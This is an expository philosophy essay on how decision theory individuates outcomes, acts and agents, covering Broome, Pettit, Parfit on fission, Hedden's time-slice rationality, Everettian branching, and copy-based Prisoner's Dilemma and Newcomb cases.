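Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may treat "home" as two outcomes if refusing to climb really is cowardly and cowardice makes a holiday at home worse. Herb may not treat "Fiat" as two outcomes, because a Fiat share is no worse when Volkswagen is also on the list.

Broome also offers a version in which people may split outcomes as finely as they like, but must be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in this way. If staying at home is not cowardly, Maurice must be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home. But he ranks one at the top and the other at the bottom, so his preferences are inconsistent, as they were before the split.

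Both versions need a normative principle before the theory can be applied. Somebody has to judge that cowardice is a good reason for a preference and that the name of a rival share is not. This judgement can't come from the axioms, which only restrict which preferences can be held together, and a Humean can't accept it because it rules out some preferences individually. Broome concludes that nobody can be a moderate Humean.

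Other cases are harder to judge. In Filipović's variation, Maurice expects to spend a holiday at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit some. That feeling might make it rational to treat staying home after refusing the mountains as a different outcome from staying home otherwise. Filipović argues that we can't tell whether the feeling changes the outcome's value until we know whether Maurice may rationally distinguish the two outcomes, which is what the rule was supposed to determine. The reply that an unpleasant feeling is simply a bad thing to have would also excuse Herb if buying Fiat in sight of Volkswagen would make him miserable.

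### Rules based on what the agent cares about

James Dreier (1996) tried to rescue the Humean view with a test that uses only the agent's own preferences. If Maurice prefers "home, having refused Rome" to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, then by transitivity he must prefer "home, having refused Rome" to mountaineering. He can never make that last choice, because anyone who stays at home when mountaineering is on offer has refused mountaineering. But he can imagine it by asking whether he would rather stay at home if there were nothing cowardly about it. If he would still rather climb, his preferences are inconsistent. Transitivity therefore still rules out some combinations of preferences after the split.

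But it rules out very little of what people do. Maurice would make the same three choices whether he passed the test or failed it. Filipović points out that Herb passes too, as long as his imaginary preferences match his real ones.

Mamou objects that reasonable people can fail Dreier's test. His example is Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. She prefers home to Rome because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. There is no reason to think she would prefer "home, having refused Rome" to mountaineering. But in her case the outcome that needs to be split is Rome, and she may well prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying at home. Dreier's test therefore works for her case if it covers every imaginary comparison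 that a split creates, though Mamou thinks this demands too much of agents.

Philip Pettit (1991) proposed that outcomes are different if they differ in a property the agent cares about, where caring about a property is not itself a preference among outcomes. Maurice cares about not being a coward, so he may count "home" as more than one outcome. Herb, as Filipović first describes him, cares only about returns. Having Volkswagen as an option doesn't affect the return on Fiat, so Pettit's proposal gives Herb no grounds for counting "Fiat" as more than one outcome.

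Pettit's rule also leaves some cycles in place. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, describes three apartments with the same rent:

| | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

A tenant choosing among apartments A, B and C might prefer B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its view and commute. None of these properties depends on which apartment the tenant refused. If the tenant cares about nothing else, getting an apartment can't be split into different outcomes according to which one was refused, and the preferences really are cyclical.

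Pettit's rule seems the most natural so far, but to use it we must know what people care about without relying on how they rank outcomes. Pettit accepted that this makes decision theory depend on everyday psychology. The rule also gives no grounds for criticizing an investor who sincerely cares, for its own sake, about which shares are listed together.

Mamou would settle the description before decision theory begins. He argues that everyone who applies the theory assumes the description includes everything relevant that the agent cares about. Maurice can't claim this for both the list of three outcomes and the list of four. He is irrational if the list of three is complete, but not if the list of four is. A separate theory of representation would have to determine which list is right. This makes the outcomes an input from outside decision theory, and it protects the axioms from the charge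 that they are empty. But Mamou has not yet supplied the theory of representation, and Filipović doubts that it could exclude Herb while still respecting whatever agents find relevant.

### A formal limit on splitting

Splitting outcomes can protect axioms about risk as well as transitivity. In a case that Thoma discusses in a survey of decision theory, two lotteries each have 100 tickets, 99 of which win a trip to Venice. The last ticket leaves you at home, with a film about Venice in one lottery and nothing to do in the other. On an ordinary evening you would rather watch the film, but after just missing the trip you would rather be bored. Standard theory doesn't let your preference between the two evenings depend on what the other tickets would have won. But watching the film while disappointed can reasonably count as a separate outcome, and then you break no axiom.

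Other people are cautious about risk without expecting to feel disappointed. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak considers a bet worth 100 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Its expected utility is 50, but she thinks a rational agent may give more weight to the worse result and value the bet at 25. Richard Pettigrew found a formula for splitting outcomes so that such an agent maximises expected utility in the ordinary way. Winning 100 in this bet counts as a different outcome from getting a guaranteed 100, and the formula gives the win a utility of 50. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25.

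Because a formula fixes the new utilities, this kind of splitting can't justify every pattern of choice. Buchak had argued that no rule could achieve this and still give consistent utilities, but she grants that Pettigrew's does. She still objects that the new utilities don't measure anything recognisable. The zero point on a utility scale is arbitrary, so adding 100 to every utility shouldn't change how an agent ranks outcomes. For this agent and this bet, Pettigrew's formula multiplies the worse utility by 1.5 and the better one by 0.5. On the original scale, losing gets 1.5 × 0 = 0 and winning gets 0.5 × 100 = 50. After the addition, losing gets 1.5 × 100 = 150 and winning gets 0.5 × 200 = 100, so losing ranks above winning. The bet as a whole still has the right value, but it is hard to believe that the agent's view of winning and losing has changed.

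### Paying to end up where you started

The usual practical argument for transitivity is that people with cyclical preferences will pay to end up with what they already had. A tenant with such preferences will swap apartment A for B, then B for C, and then pay $25 to swap C for A. Could this kind of loss show which outcomes are the same?

A travel agent could treat Maurice in a similar way. For a small fee each time, the agent sells him Rome in place of mountaineering, home in place of Rome, and mountaineering in place of home. Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice, because offering mountaineering a second time turns his pleasant holiday at home into a cowardly one, which is like stealing his shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the travel agent uses no special knowledge or power, only Maurice's own preferences. They agree about the transactions but disagree about whether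 Maurice kept the same holiday while the offers changed. The argument was supposed to settle that question, but it has to assume an answer.

Thoma finds a related gap even in the tenant's case. If we know only how the tenant ranks complete outcomes, we can't say why ending up with "A, minus $25" is worse than ending up with C, because the tenant prefers A to both. To explain why the loss is bad, we have to mention a simpler desire, such as the desire for money. That leads back to Pettit's kind of rule, which starts from what people care about.

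### Flipping a switch and alerting a prowler

Acts raise a similar problem. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson describes someone who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson held that these are four descriptions of one act.

In Jaegwon Kim's theory, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events*, an event is an object's having a property at a time, written [x, P, t]. Events are identical only if all three parts match. Flipping a switch and alerting a prowler are different properties, so the person's flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are two events. Many philosophers think the theory produces too many events, since it may imply that a stroll and a leisurely stroll are different events even when someone takes only one walk. Jonathan Bennett suggested that Kim was confusing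 events with facts. It is one fact that someone flipped the switch and another that they alerted a prowler, but this doesn't show that they did two things.

Davidson at first held that events are the same if they have the same causes and effects. These causes and effects are events too, so the criterion only relates events to one another. Mellor (1998) observes in *Events and facts* that we may still need people and things to identify some events to begin with, as in "Hume's death". Davidson later preferred to identify events by their place and time. But if a metal ball warms up while it spins, this criterion seems to make the warming and the spinning one event.

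David Lewis took an event to be a property of regions of space and time. He allowed two events to occupy the same region if different features are essential to them. When someone says hello loudly, for example, one event is a hello that could have been quiet, and another is essentially loud. But he was reluctant to accept events that are essentially tied to what happens elsewhere. If someone flips a light switch and so alerts a prowler, he would probably treat the alerting as the flip itself, described by its effect.

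We can calculate expected utility without choosing between these theories, but we need finer distinctions than Davidson's. Suppose the light is worth 2 to the person, alerting a prowler is worth –5, and there is a 10% chance that a prowler is outside. Flipping the switch is then worth 2 – 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, compared with 0 for leaving the light off. "I flip the switch and alert a prowler" is worth 2 – 5 = –3. If a prowler is there, Davidson would say that "I flip the switch" and "I flip the switch and alert a prowler" describe the same act. They still get different values, for the same reason as "I eat a berry from this shrub" and "I eat a blueberry" in Schwarz's example.

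A difference between two acts or outcomes can alter the result if the agent cares about it, or if it affects the probability of something the agent cares about. Other differences, such as whether the light switch went up or down, can't. It also doesn't matter whether turning on the light and illuminating the room count as one event or two, as long as nobody adds the value of the light twice.

People who get their probabilities by counting states are an exception. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) discusses the Laplace Rule, which gives every state an equal probability when the agent has none to go on. With two states, "prowler" and "no prowler", flipping the switch is worth 2 – 5/2 = –0.5, so the person should leave the light off. If we divide "no prowler" into "no prowler, raining" and "no prowler, dry", the chance of a prowler falls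 to a third. Flipping is then worth 2 – 5/3, or about 0.33, so the person should turn the light on, even though the rain makes no difference to anything they want.

### Outcomes that mention the agent

In Kim's theory, an event's identity depends partly on who acts. He thought that Sebastian could have taken the same stroll a little earlier, but that if Mario had gone instead, it would have been a different stroll. So in the twins' game, we can't say whether pressing the two buttons is one act or two without knowing how many agents there are. But we can't always identify the agents first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) notes that we sometimes identify a person through an event, as when we look for the author of *Waverley* by finding out who wrote it.

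Outcomes have the same difficulty, since Savage's consequences are things that might happen to "the person". Compare "I get 3" with "my copy gets 3". To a player who cares only about their own payoff, the first is worth 3 and the second is worth nothing. If the copy is also the player, both are worth 3. Adding the payoffs from the two rooms gives this table:

| | Your copy cooperates | Your copy defects |
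|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| You defect | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

You still choose only the move in your own room, and CDT still treats the other move as fixed. But cooperating is now better by 1 if the copy cooperates and by 3 if it defects, so CDT recommends cooperation. The options, probabilities and causal facts are the same as when it recommended defection, and only whose payoffs count as yours has changed.

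A player who regards the copy as somebody else, but cares about it as much as themselves, would get the same table as a player who regards the copy as themselves. Two outcomes can therefore have the same value even when the people in them are different. The game assumes that each player cares only about their own payoff, but we can't use this assumption to fill in the table until we know which payoffs are the player's own.

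To apply the rules for splitting outcomes, we need to know already whether a player and their copy are the same agent. Under Broome's rule, we ask whether it is rational to prefer "5 for me and 0 for my copy" to the reverse. For a selfish player, it is rational if the copy is another person, but it is hard to see why it would be if the player is both. Under Pettit's rule, we ask whether the player cares that a payoff is theirs. A selfish player does, but which payoffs are theirs depends on who the player is.

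We could avoid the word "I" and describe the outcome as "the person in the left room gets 5 and the person in the right room gets 0". Both players could accept this description, but a selfish player couldn't give it a utility without knowing whether they were the person on the left, the person on the right or both. So, at least for a selfish agent, we can't settle which outcomes are the same before we settle who the agent is.

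## Whether the agent is the same over time

A selfish player has to know which payoffs are theirs, and most payoffs come after the choice. Someone who saves for retirement gives up money now so that an older person will have more. Saving is prudent if that older person is the same agent, and generous if not.

John Locke argued in the 1690s that a later person is you if they remember your experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) recounts Thomas Reid's objection. An old general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered stealing apples as a boy, but the general has forgotten the apples. On Locke's view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy. It follows that the general is the boy, but Locke's view also implies that he isn't, because he doesn't remember what the boy did.

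In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit repaired the account by using overlapping chains. A later person is psychologically connected to an earlier one to the extent that they remember what the earlier person did, carry out that person's intentions, or keep that person's beliefs and desires. The two are continuous if a chain of strong connections links them, as it links the general to the boy. Parfit called connectedness and continuity together Relation R. On his account, a later person is you if they, and nobody else, stand in this relation to you.

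### One person, two successors

The words "and nobody else does" are there because of fission. In Parfit's case, surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different body, and either half can carry your memories and character. If only one transplant worked, most people would say that you had survived. If both work, two people wake up, and each remembers your life and intends to finish what you started. You can't be identical to both, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are two people. Nothing favours one over the other, so Parfit concluded that you are neither.

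Parfit didn't think dividing into two people was as bad as dying. Your relation to each of them includes everything your relation to a single survivor would have, and it would be strange if a second success turned the first into a failure. So Relation R, not identity, must be what matters in ordinary survival. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008) sums up Parfit's view of identity as Relation R plus uniqueness, where uniqueness usually has no importance of its own.

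David Lewis resisted this conclusion by holding that there were two people all along, who shared a body until the operation. On this view, identity can still be what matters. But any decision before the operation is made by two people with different futures, so it is still hard to say who is choosing.

Suppose a theory holds that you should maximise your own future good, and that the night before the operation you can either spend $1,000 or invest it so that each survivor gets $1,500. If only one transplant will work, the theory implies that you should invest. If both will work and you are neither survivor, your own future good ends tonight, so it implies that you should spend the money. That seems absurd, since the only difference between the cases is that a second person will benefit from the investment.

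The theory could replace "your own" with "R-related to you", but it would then need a rule for weighing two successors against each other, which a theory written for people with one future doesn't need. Suppose one plan gives a benefit of 10 to one successor and 0 to the other, and another plan gives 4 to each. The first plan has the larger total, 10 against 8, but someone who wants neither successor to do badly will prefer the second.

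Relation R also comes in degrees. Suppose some savings are worth 60 to you if you spend them now and 100 to the person you will be at seventy. If you expect that person to have only half the usual connections to you, and discount their good in proportion, the savings count for 50 and you may spend them now. Parfit thought this discounting was rationally permissible but not required. He also thought one could defend the more extreme claim that, without some deeper fact of identity, we have no reason for special concern about our own futures. Hummel (2018), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, replies that we have always cared about our later selves because of other relations we have to them, not merely because they would be us, and that those relations remain without the deeper fact.

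Fission is a much smaller problem for expected-utility theory, which lets an agent care about anything. Price (2008) points out in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that a person making decisions on their deathbed can weigh outcomes they won't live to see. A species whose members all died straight after choosing could use the same theory. The theory's utilities measure what the agent wants at the time of the decision, and the agent may want someone to have a comfortable old age whether or not they will be that person.

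### Hedden's time slices

Brian Hedden builds a general theory of rationality on a similar thought. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, treats the relation between two time slices of one person as no different, for judging their rationality, from the relation between two people. He holds two theses:

- Synchronicity: the attitudes you ought to have now don't depend directly on your attitudes at other times. The past matters only through what it has left in your present mind.
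- Impartiality: your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should influence you in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

That paper deals with belief, but Hedden's earlier thesis applies the same idea to action, so that what you ought to do also depends only on your present mental state. This is why he limits your options to the decisions you can make now. On his view, no basic requirement of rationality refers to personal identity over time.

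His main argument uses a version of fission. A machine in New York scans a woman called Pre, destroys her body, and builds one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. When the Los Angeles duplicate, Lefty, learns something new, the standard rule, conditionalisation, requires her new probability for any claim to equal her old probability for it given what she has just learned. But Pre's probabilities count as Lefty's old ones only if Lefty is Pre. If she isn't, then under the rule she counts as someone who has just come into existence and may start from any reasonable probabilities. So Lefty would have to solve the problem of personal identity before she could work out what to believe, even about the weather. Hedden thinks it is obvious that she only needs to consult her evidence.

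One could rewrite the rule in terms of Relation R. Hedden objects that this relation comes in degrees, and that nobody has a formula for how strongly a partial connection to an earlier person should bind you to that person's probabilities. He also asks why the relation should bear on what is true. An earlier person's connection to you is usually no evidence about the weather, for example.

Hedden's other argument starts from internalism, the view that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given your own perspective. He takes your perspective to be your present mental state. In an example he borrows, a fair coin decides whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, then when you arrive the guardians will replace your memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. You go by the mountains, and on the way you are certain of it. Once you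 arrive, your confidence should fall to 50%, because you would have the same memories whichever way you had come. But conditionalisation leaves you certain, because you have learned nothing new.

Sarah Moss defends a closely related view in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015). She holds that what is rational for you at a time depends entirely on your mental states at that time, and that facts about what is rational at a time are the fundamental facts about rationality. On her view, we can still call someone rational over a whole year, but only as a summary of how rational they were at each moment.

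The claim that momentary facts are fundamental is the harder one to defend. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, compares it to Zeno's argument that an arrow never moves because it doesn't move at any single instant. Some things happen only over an interval. For example, people often disobey the order "Don't move!", though nobody can do so at an instant. Podgorski argues that reasoning also takes time and can be judged as a process. A series of lightning strikes to the head might leave someone with exactly the right probabilities, but it wouldn't be good reasoning. He adds that Relation R consists of causal ties between mental states, so it is unsurprising that norms on reasoning should apply to people linked by it.

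Podgorski's objection is persuasive, but it doesn't show that rational norms depend on personal identity. If Pre begins a proof and Lefty finishes it, we can judge the whole proof without deciding whether they are the same person. A time-slice theorist might even accept norms on reasoning, provided those norms derive from norms on the states that reasoning produces.

### Changing your mind and losing money

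If no basic norm connects a person's stages, it is hard to say what is wrong with someone who keeps changing their mind. For beliefs, Hedden answers that each body of evidence supports exactly one state of opinion. If a physicist adopts a different interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without new evidence, most of those opinions must therefore be unsupported. Many philosophers reject this premise, but if it is true, it explains the physicist's mistake without a norm that connects stages.

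Hedden accepts that the answer doesn't carry over to preferences, since reason doesn't require anyone to prefer chocolate to vanilla. A review of his later book, *Reasons without Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a student who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist, and so never finishes a degree. Each day, her choice of subject fits her wish for a degree. The reviewer concludes that she can't count as irrational at any moment under Hedden's theory, but suggests that she may lack decisiveness rather than rationality.

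The traditional argument for norms over time is that people who violate them will lose money. Suppose you think a claim E has a probability of 50%, and that another claim H has a probability of 75% if E is true. But if you learn E, you will put H at only 65%, which violates conditionalisation. On Monday a bookie gives you a cent to take Bets 1 and 2. On Tuesday you find out whether E is true, and if it is, the bookie gives you another cent to take Bet 3:

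| | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E false | $0 | –$5 | Not offered | –$5 |
| E true, H true | $25 | $5 | –$35 | –$5 |
| E true, H false | –$75 | $5 | $65 | –$5 |

Each bet is fair by the probabilities you hold that day, so the extra cent makes it worth taking. Together the bets lose you $5 whatever happens.

Hedden replies that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma between your Monday self and your Tuesday self. Suppose E is true. Bet 3 then has an expected value of 0.75 × (–35) + 0.25 × 65 = –$10 by Monday's probabilities. Bets 1 and 2 together have an expected value of 0.65 × 25 + 0.35 × (–75) + 5 = –$5 by Tuesday's. So each self would like the other to refuse, but each gains a cent by accepting. Hedden says that the two selves, like two prisoners who defect, both do badly without either being irrational. Calling the loss irrational already assumes that a person's stages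 have to coordinate in a way that two people don't.

You presumably care about your later self more than one prisoner cares about the other. Hedden answers that any such concern should already show up in your present preferences. The two selves want the same money but disagree about which bets will win it. On Monday you would pay almost $5 to stop yourself from taking Bet 3, since there is a 50% chance that you will be offered it and lose an average of $10. But refusing Monday's bets wouldn't help unless you could bind your Tuesday self. I think this defence succeeds against the betting argument.

 

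### Korsgaard and Bratman on acting over time

Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit in 1989 that identity over time is a practical matter. She grants, for the sake of argument, that no deep fact makes her the same as the person who will have her body in ten years, but she still thinks she has reasons to regard that person as the same agent. Anomaly reconstructs two arguments for this, one of which is that friendships, careers and projects take time, so anyone who engages in them both presupposes and builds an identity that lasts. In Korsgaard's words, "you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead".

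In the other argument, Korsgaard supposes that a series of different agents occupies your body. She first suggests that they would have to cooperate to get anything done. Anomaly points out that this can't be cooperation for mutual benefit, because a later agent can't do anything for an earlier one in return. Korsgaard goes on to argue that whichever agent is present must identify with something that lasts, because almost any plan it makes will carry it into the future.

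Anomaly accepts that projects and plans require some continuity but denies that they require a single agent for a whole life. A friendship can last a few months and a rewarding project a few weeks, and people can stay friends while changing a great deal. This is compatible with Parfit's view, since his Relation R provides as much continuity as a project needs.

Korsgaard also accused Parfit of deriving an "ought" from an "is". Anomaly replies that Parfit starts from an "ought", the assumption that we have reason to promote our own good. Facts about identity then affect only how far into the future that reason extends.

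Fission is a good test of Korsgaard's claim. Suppose Pre has a half-written book and two small children. Before she enters the machine, she arranges for Lefty to finish the book and for the San Francisco duplicate to look after the children. She can make this plan and act on it while believing that she will be neither of them. So acting for the future doesn't require treating anyone in it as oneself. Korsgaard could still insist that Pre must regard herself as one agent while she thinks the plan through and signs the papers. That is plausible, but it only requires her to see herself as one agent for an afternoon.

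Michael Bratman gives plans a more modest role. People don't have time to work out everything at once, so they settle on partial plans and fill in the details later. If you decide on Monday to visit your sister on Saturday, you can stop asking whether to go and start thinking about trains. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one norm that applies over time, requiring people to fill in such plans.

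Suppose the last tickets go on sale on Thursday morning and will be gone by noon. A time-slice theorist can criticise you for still intending to go on Thursday while refusing to buy a ticket, because you hold those conflicting attitudes at the same time. But if you simply drop the plan on Thursday, your attitudes are consistent again. To criticise that, one has to connect Thursday with Monday or find a reason you have on Thursday to keep the plan. Often there is such a reason, since reopening the question takes effort and your decision to go is some evidence that going is best. But these reasons don't cover cases like the student's, where several plans are equally good and only sticking to one of them would achieve anything. In those cases, Bratman's approach explains something that the time-slice view has to attribute to character.

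Bratman also thinks that plans help tie a person's stages together into one agent. If so, this unity results partly from people's decisions and comes in degrees. Pre's plan for the book would tie her to Lefty, whoever Lefty is.

### What belongs to a slice

If Hedden is right, decision theory can do without a theory of how people persist. It still needs an account of what belongs to a time-slice, as Hedden (2019) recognises in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*. It is irrational for one agent to believe both a claim and its negation, but not for two people to disagree. To apply this rule, we have to count the agents present at a time, and in some cases it is unclear whether there is more than one. People whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated are a standard example, since their two hands sometimes work against each other.

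Hedden rejects the criteria that might settle such cases. He concludes that there are vastly more agents than we thought, and that our purposes in calling agents rational or irrational determine which of them we should focus on.

This works better for an observer than for someone who has to choose. In the twins' game, the person in the left room and the pair of players may both count as agents, and CDT gives them opposite advice. An observer can discuss whichever agent is of interest, but a player can't appeal to their own purposes in the same way, because the person's purposes and the pair's may differ.

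Korsgaard also argues that you are one agent at a single moment because you have to act and have only one body to act with, so you must settle on one course of action even when your motives conflict. This is a reason to count everything that drives one body as one agent, but it leaves open whether one line of reasoning that drives two bodies is one agent or two.

Another question is how long a slice lasts. Hedden describes decisions as instantaneous or nearly so, but Podgorski notes that people take at least some time to respond to evidence, and that it is vague which slices can be assessed for rationality. Nobody can compare two options within a slice that is too short. If the slice is long enough for a comparison, something has to unite its earlier and later parts, and the obvious candidate is the sort of causal connection that makes up Relation R. Hedden could reply that a decision is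 right or wrong given the agent's state at the moment of deciding, and that the preceding deliberation is only how the agent got into that state. Then a slice can be as short as we like, but the theory doesn't cover how an agent should deliberate.

### A coin toss for one person or three

The essay *You're Not One "You"* gives a simple case in which what a person should do seems to depend on whether they are the same agent at different times. Someone offers you a game with a fair coin. If it lands tails, they ask you to pay $1. If it lands heads, you get $2, but only if an almost perfect predictor judged that you would have paid on tails. You accept, and the coin lands tails. Should you pay?

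| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay on tails | $2 | –$1 | $0.50 |
| You would refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, it is better to be someone who would pay after tails, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses you a dollar. Under CDT, you should refuse because paying causes no benefit. You should also refuse under EDT, since you already know that the coin landed tails. Under functional decision theory, you should pay because the procedure that produces your answer also determines what the predictor expects.

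The essay then retells the story with three people. Alice accepts the game. If the coin lands heads, Bob gets $2, provided the predictor judges that Clare would have paid on tails. If it lands tails, someone asks Clare for $1. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves. For Alice, the game is worth $0.50 if Clare would pay. But Clare would lose a dollar for a stranger's chance of winning, and few people would call her irrational for refusing. Alice corresponds to you before the toss, Bob to you after heads, and Clare to you after tails. If these stages of you are as separate as the three people are, you aren't irrational to refuse either.

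On this view, it also makes sense to bind yourself before the toss. Alice should be willing to spend up to 50 cents on a contract that forces Clare to pay. Defenders of functional decision theory often count this need for contracts against CDT and EDT. The essay regards such contracts as an ordinary way for one agent to deal with another who has different aims.

It is less clear that being one person would give you a reason to pay. Suppose you are certainly the same person before and after the toss, and want that person's life to go as well as possible. The coin has landed tails, so that person loses $1 if you pay and nothing if you refuse. You should still refuse. Caring about Bob as much as about herself wouldn't give Clare a reason to pay either, because she knows that he gets nothing on tails whatever she does.

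Clare has a reason to pay only if she judges her act by its value before the toss, or if the choice isn't hers alone. If a single decision covers both results of the toss, the options are the two rows of the table, and paying is better by 50 cents. So the agent who pays must include the stage that would have seen heads, which never existed, as well as the stages that did. No ordinary theory of personal identity joins you to someone who might have existed if a coin had landed differently.

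A commenter on the essay mentioned a variant, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, in which people who would always pay do better whichever way the coin lands. Someone asks you for $1 after either result, and you get $2 if the predictor judges that you would have paid after the other one. People who would always pay gain $1, and people who would always refuse gain nothing. This makes it harder to defend the idea that your possible stages are strangers. But each stage still does better by keeping the dollar, given what the predictor has already judged, just as each prisoner does better by defecting.

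The essay says that a theory must specify which stage of the agent to serve before it can classify an act as rational, and it calls this choice a free parameter. It adds that comparing the winnings of different theories can't settle the choice, since one must first decide whose winnings to compare.

Economists face a related problem when someone's preferences reverse over time. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, argue that it is arbitrary to favour the present self, the first self, or whatever most of a person's selves prefer. They argue that we need a theory of what makes someone the same person over time before we can say which self's preference has authority.

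A person making a choice has at least one reason to favour their present self, which is the only one that can choose now. An economist judging from outside has no such reason. But a theory of persistence might not help the economist much, because even if John at thirty and John at seventy are the same man, the economist must still decide which of his conflicting preferences to satisfy. Likewise, in the coin toss, everyone can agree that the person who accepted the game is the person who now sees tails, and still disagree about whether to pay.

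### Caring about many successors

In the coin toss, only one of your possible successors exists, but in Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, they all do. When a measurement has several possible results, each occurs on its own branch of the universe, with its own copy of the observer. A formula called the Born rule gives each branch a weight. Physicists ordinarily treat these weights as probabilities, but it is hard to see what they are probabilities of if every result is certain to happen.

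David Deutsch and David Wallace argue that a rational person who believes Everett should still choose as if the weights were probabilities. Hilary Greaves suggested that the weights measure how much to care about what happens on each branch. Suppose a measurement will produce two branches, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. You can arrange for your successor on the heavier branch to get 5 and the other to get 0, or for both to get 4. The weighted averages are 4.5 and 4, so Deutsch and Wallace recommend the unequal arrangement.

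Price denies that rationality requires this. In an ordinary gamble you run a risk of getting 0, but here somebody will certainly get 0, and you may reasonably care about that person. The choice is more like dividing goods among a group than betting, and many people don't think a large enough gain for some always makes up for a loss to another.

Price makes the point with a story about a shark that bites off his leg. A hospital offers to copy his other leg and attach the copy, at a small risk to his life, and he is inclined to agree. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. He is much less happy with this plan. It doesn't comfort him to know that he will be the one with two legs, or that the other ward is on a branch with very little weight.

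Price argues against trying to restore ordinary risk by asking which successor *you* will be. Suppose you are making a decision that affects a group of children, and you want to maximise their total happiness. If you then learn that you will be reincarnated as one of them, you might start to favour the child you expect to be, but rationality doesn't require this. Similarly, being uncertain which branch you will find yourself on wouldn't oblige you to favour your own branch.

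Deutsch and Wallace derive their rule from axioms that look hard to reject. One of Wallace's axioms implies that adding outcomes to an event makes it more likely, unless those outcomes are certain not to happen. Price objects that this already assumes something like likelihood. If every outcome will happen, adding one to the event doesn't obviously make the event more likely.

His own alternatives also have a difficulty. One is a rule that no successor may fall below a set minimum for the sake of modest gains to others. But in Everett's universe almost anything you do leads to disaster on some branch. If you cross the road to buy a newspaper, a bus hits some successor, and the others gain only a newspaper. The rule would forbid nearly everything unless it ignored branches with very little weight. The weights would therefore have to matter after all, though they might matter in some way other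 than as a weighted average.

This difficulty does not refute Price's more general claim. Any rule for choosing between quantum gambles is also a way of ranking whole branching futures, and decision theory covers how people should act on their preferences, but not which futures they should prefer. The same is true of the choice made before Parfit's operation. Expected-utility theory can represent someone who prefers giving 10 to one survivor and 0 to the other over giving 4 to each, or someone with the opposite preference.

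## Copies, teams and groups as single decision-makers

Someone facing fission makes one choice for two successors, but exact copies already exist separately when they choose, which raises the question of whether they make one decision or two. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a version of the twins' game in which the copies cannot differ. In it, you are an AI system in a deterministic simulation, and you want money only for yourself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away and give both of you the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand.

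The same program with the same input gives the same output, so you and your copy will both send or both take. You will get a million dollars if you send and a thousand if you take. CDT still recommends taking. For example, if you think there is a 1% chance that your copy will send, taking is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, and sending is worth $10,000. Carlsmith objects that you shouldn't expect $10,000 from sending, because you will get a million if you send.

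Carlsmith also imagines a whiteboard in each room. Whatever you write on yours, your copy writes on the other, and you couldn't make the two differ even if someone offered you ten million dollars. He concludes that you can "control" what happens in the other room without causing it, and admits that this is very strange. If the authorities made the copy on Monday and you both choose on Friday, Monday's facts already determine what the copy will do, so you also control what those facts were going to lead to. But in a deterministic world the past determines your own future too, and Carlsmith thinks you can still choose that.

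A causal decision theorist can agree that the whiteboards will match but deny that this matters. On Lewis's view, you hold the copy's act fixed to find out what difference your own act makes, not to predict what you will get. But the deterministic case makes this harder to accept, because each of CDT's comparisons includes an outcome that can't happen.

EDT can recommend sending even if the copies are imperfect. With these payoffs, a 50.05% chance that their choices match is enough, as with Lewis's replica. Giving the copies hats of different colours would probably have little effect on that chance. A light signalling that your copy had already chosen might affect it more, because your copy saw no such light and some people reason differently once they know that the other choice is in the past.

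### Not knowing which copy you are

Some people have tried to show that CDT can recommend taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor works by running a detailed simulation of you, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person, and you care only about how much the real person gets. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If you are the real person, taking both boxes gains $1,000. If you are equally likely to be either, taking one box is better in expectation by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

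Carlsmith replies that this depends on what the simulation wants. The predictor will shut it down as soon as it has chosen, so a simulation that cares only about itself gains nothing from either choice. If you are selfish and unsure whether you are the simulation or the real person, the $499,500 advantage of taking one box disappears. Taking both boxes is then better by 0.5 × $1,000 = $500.

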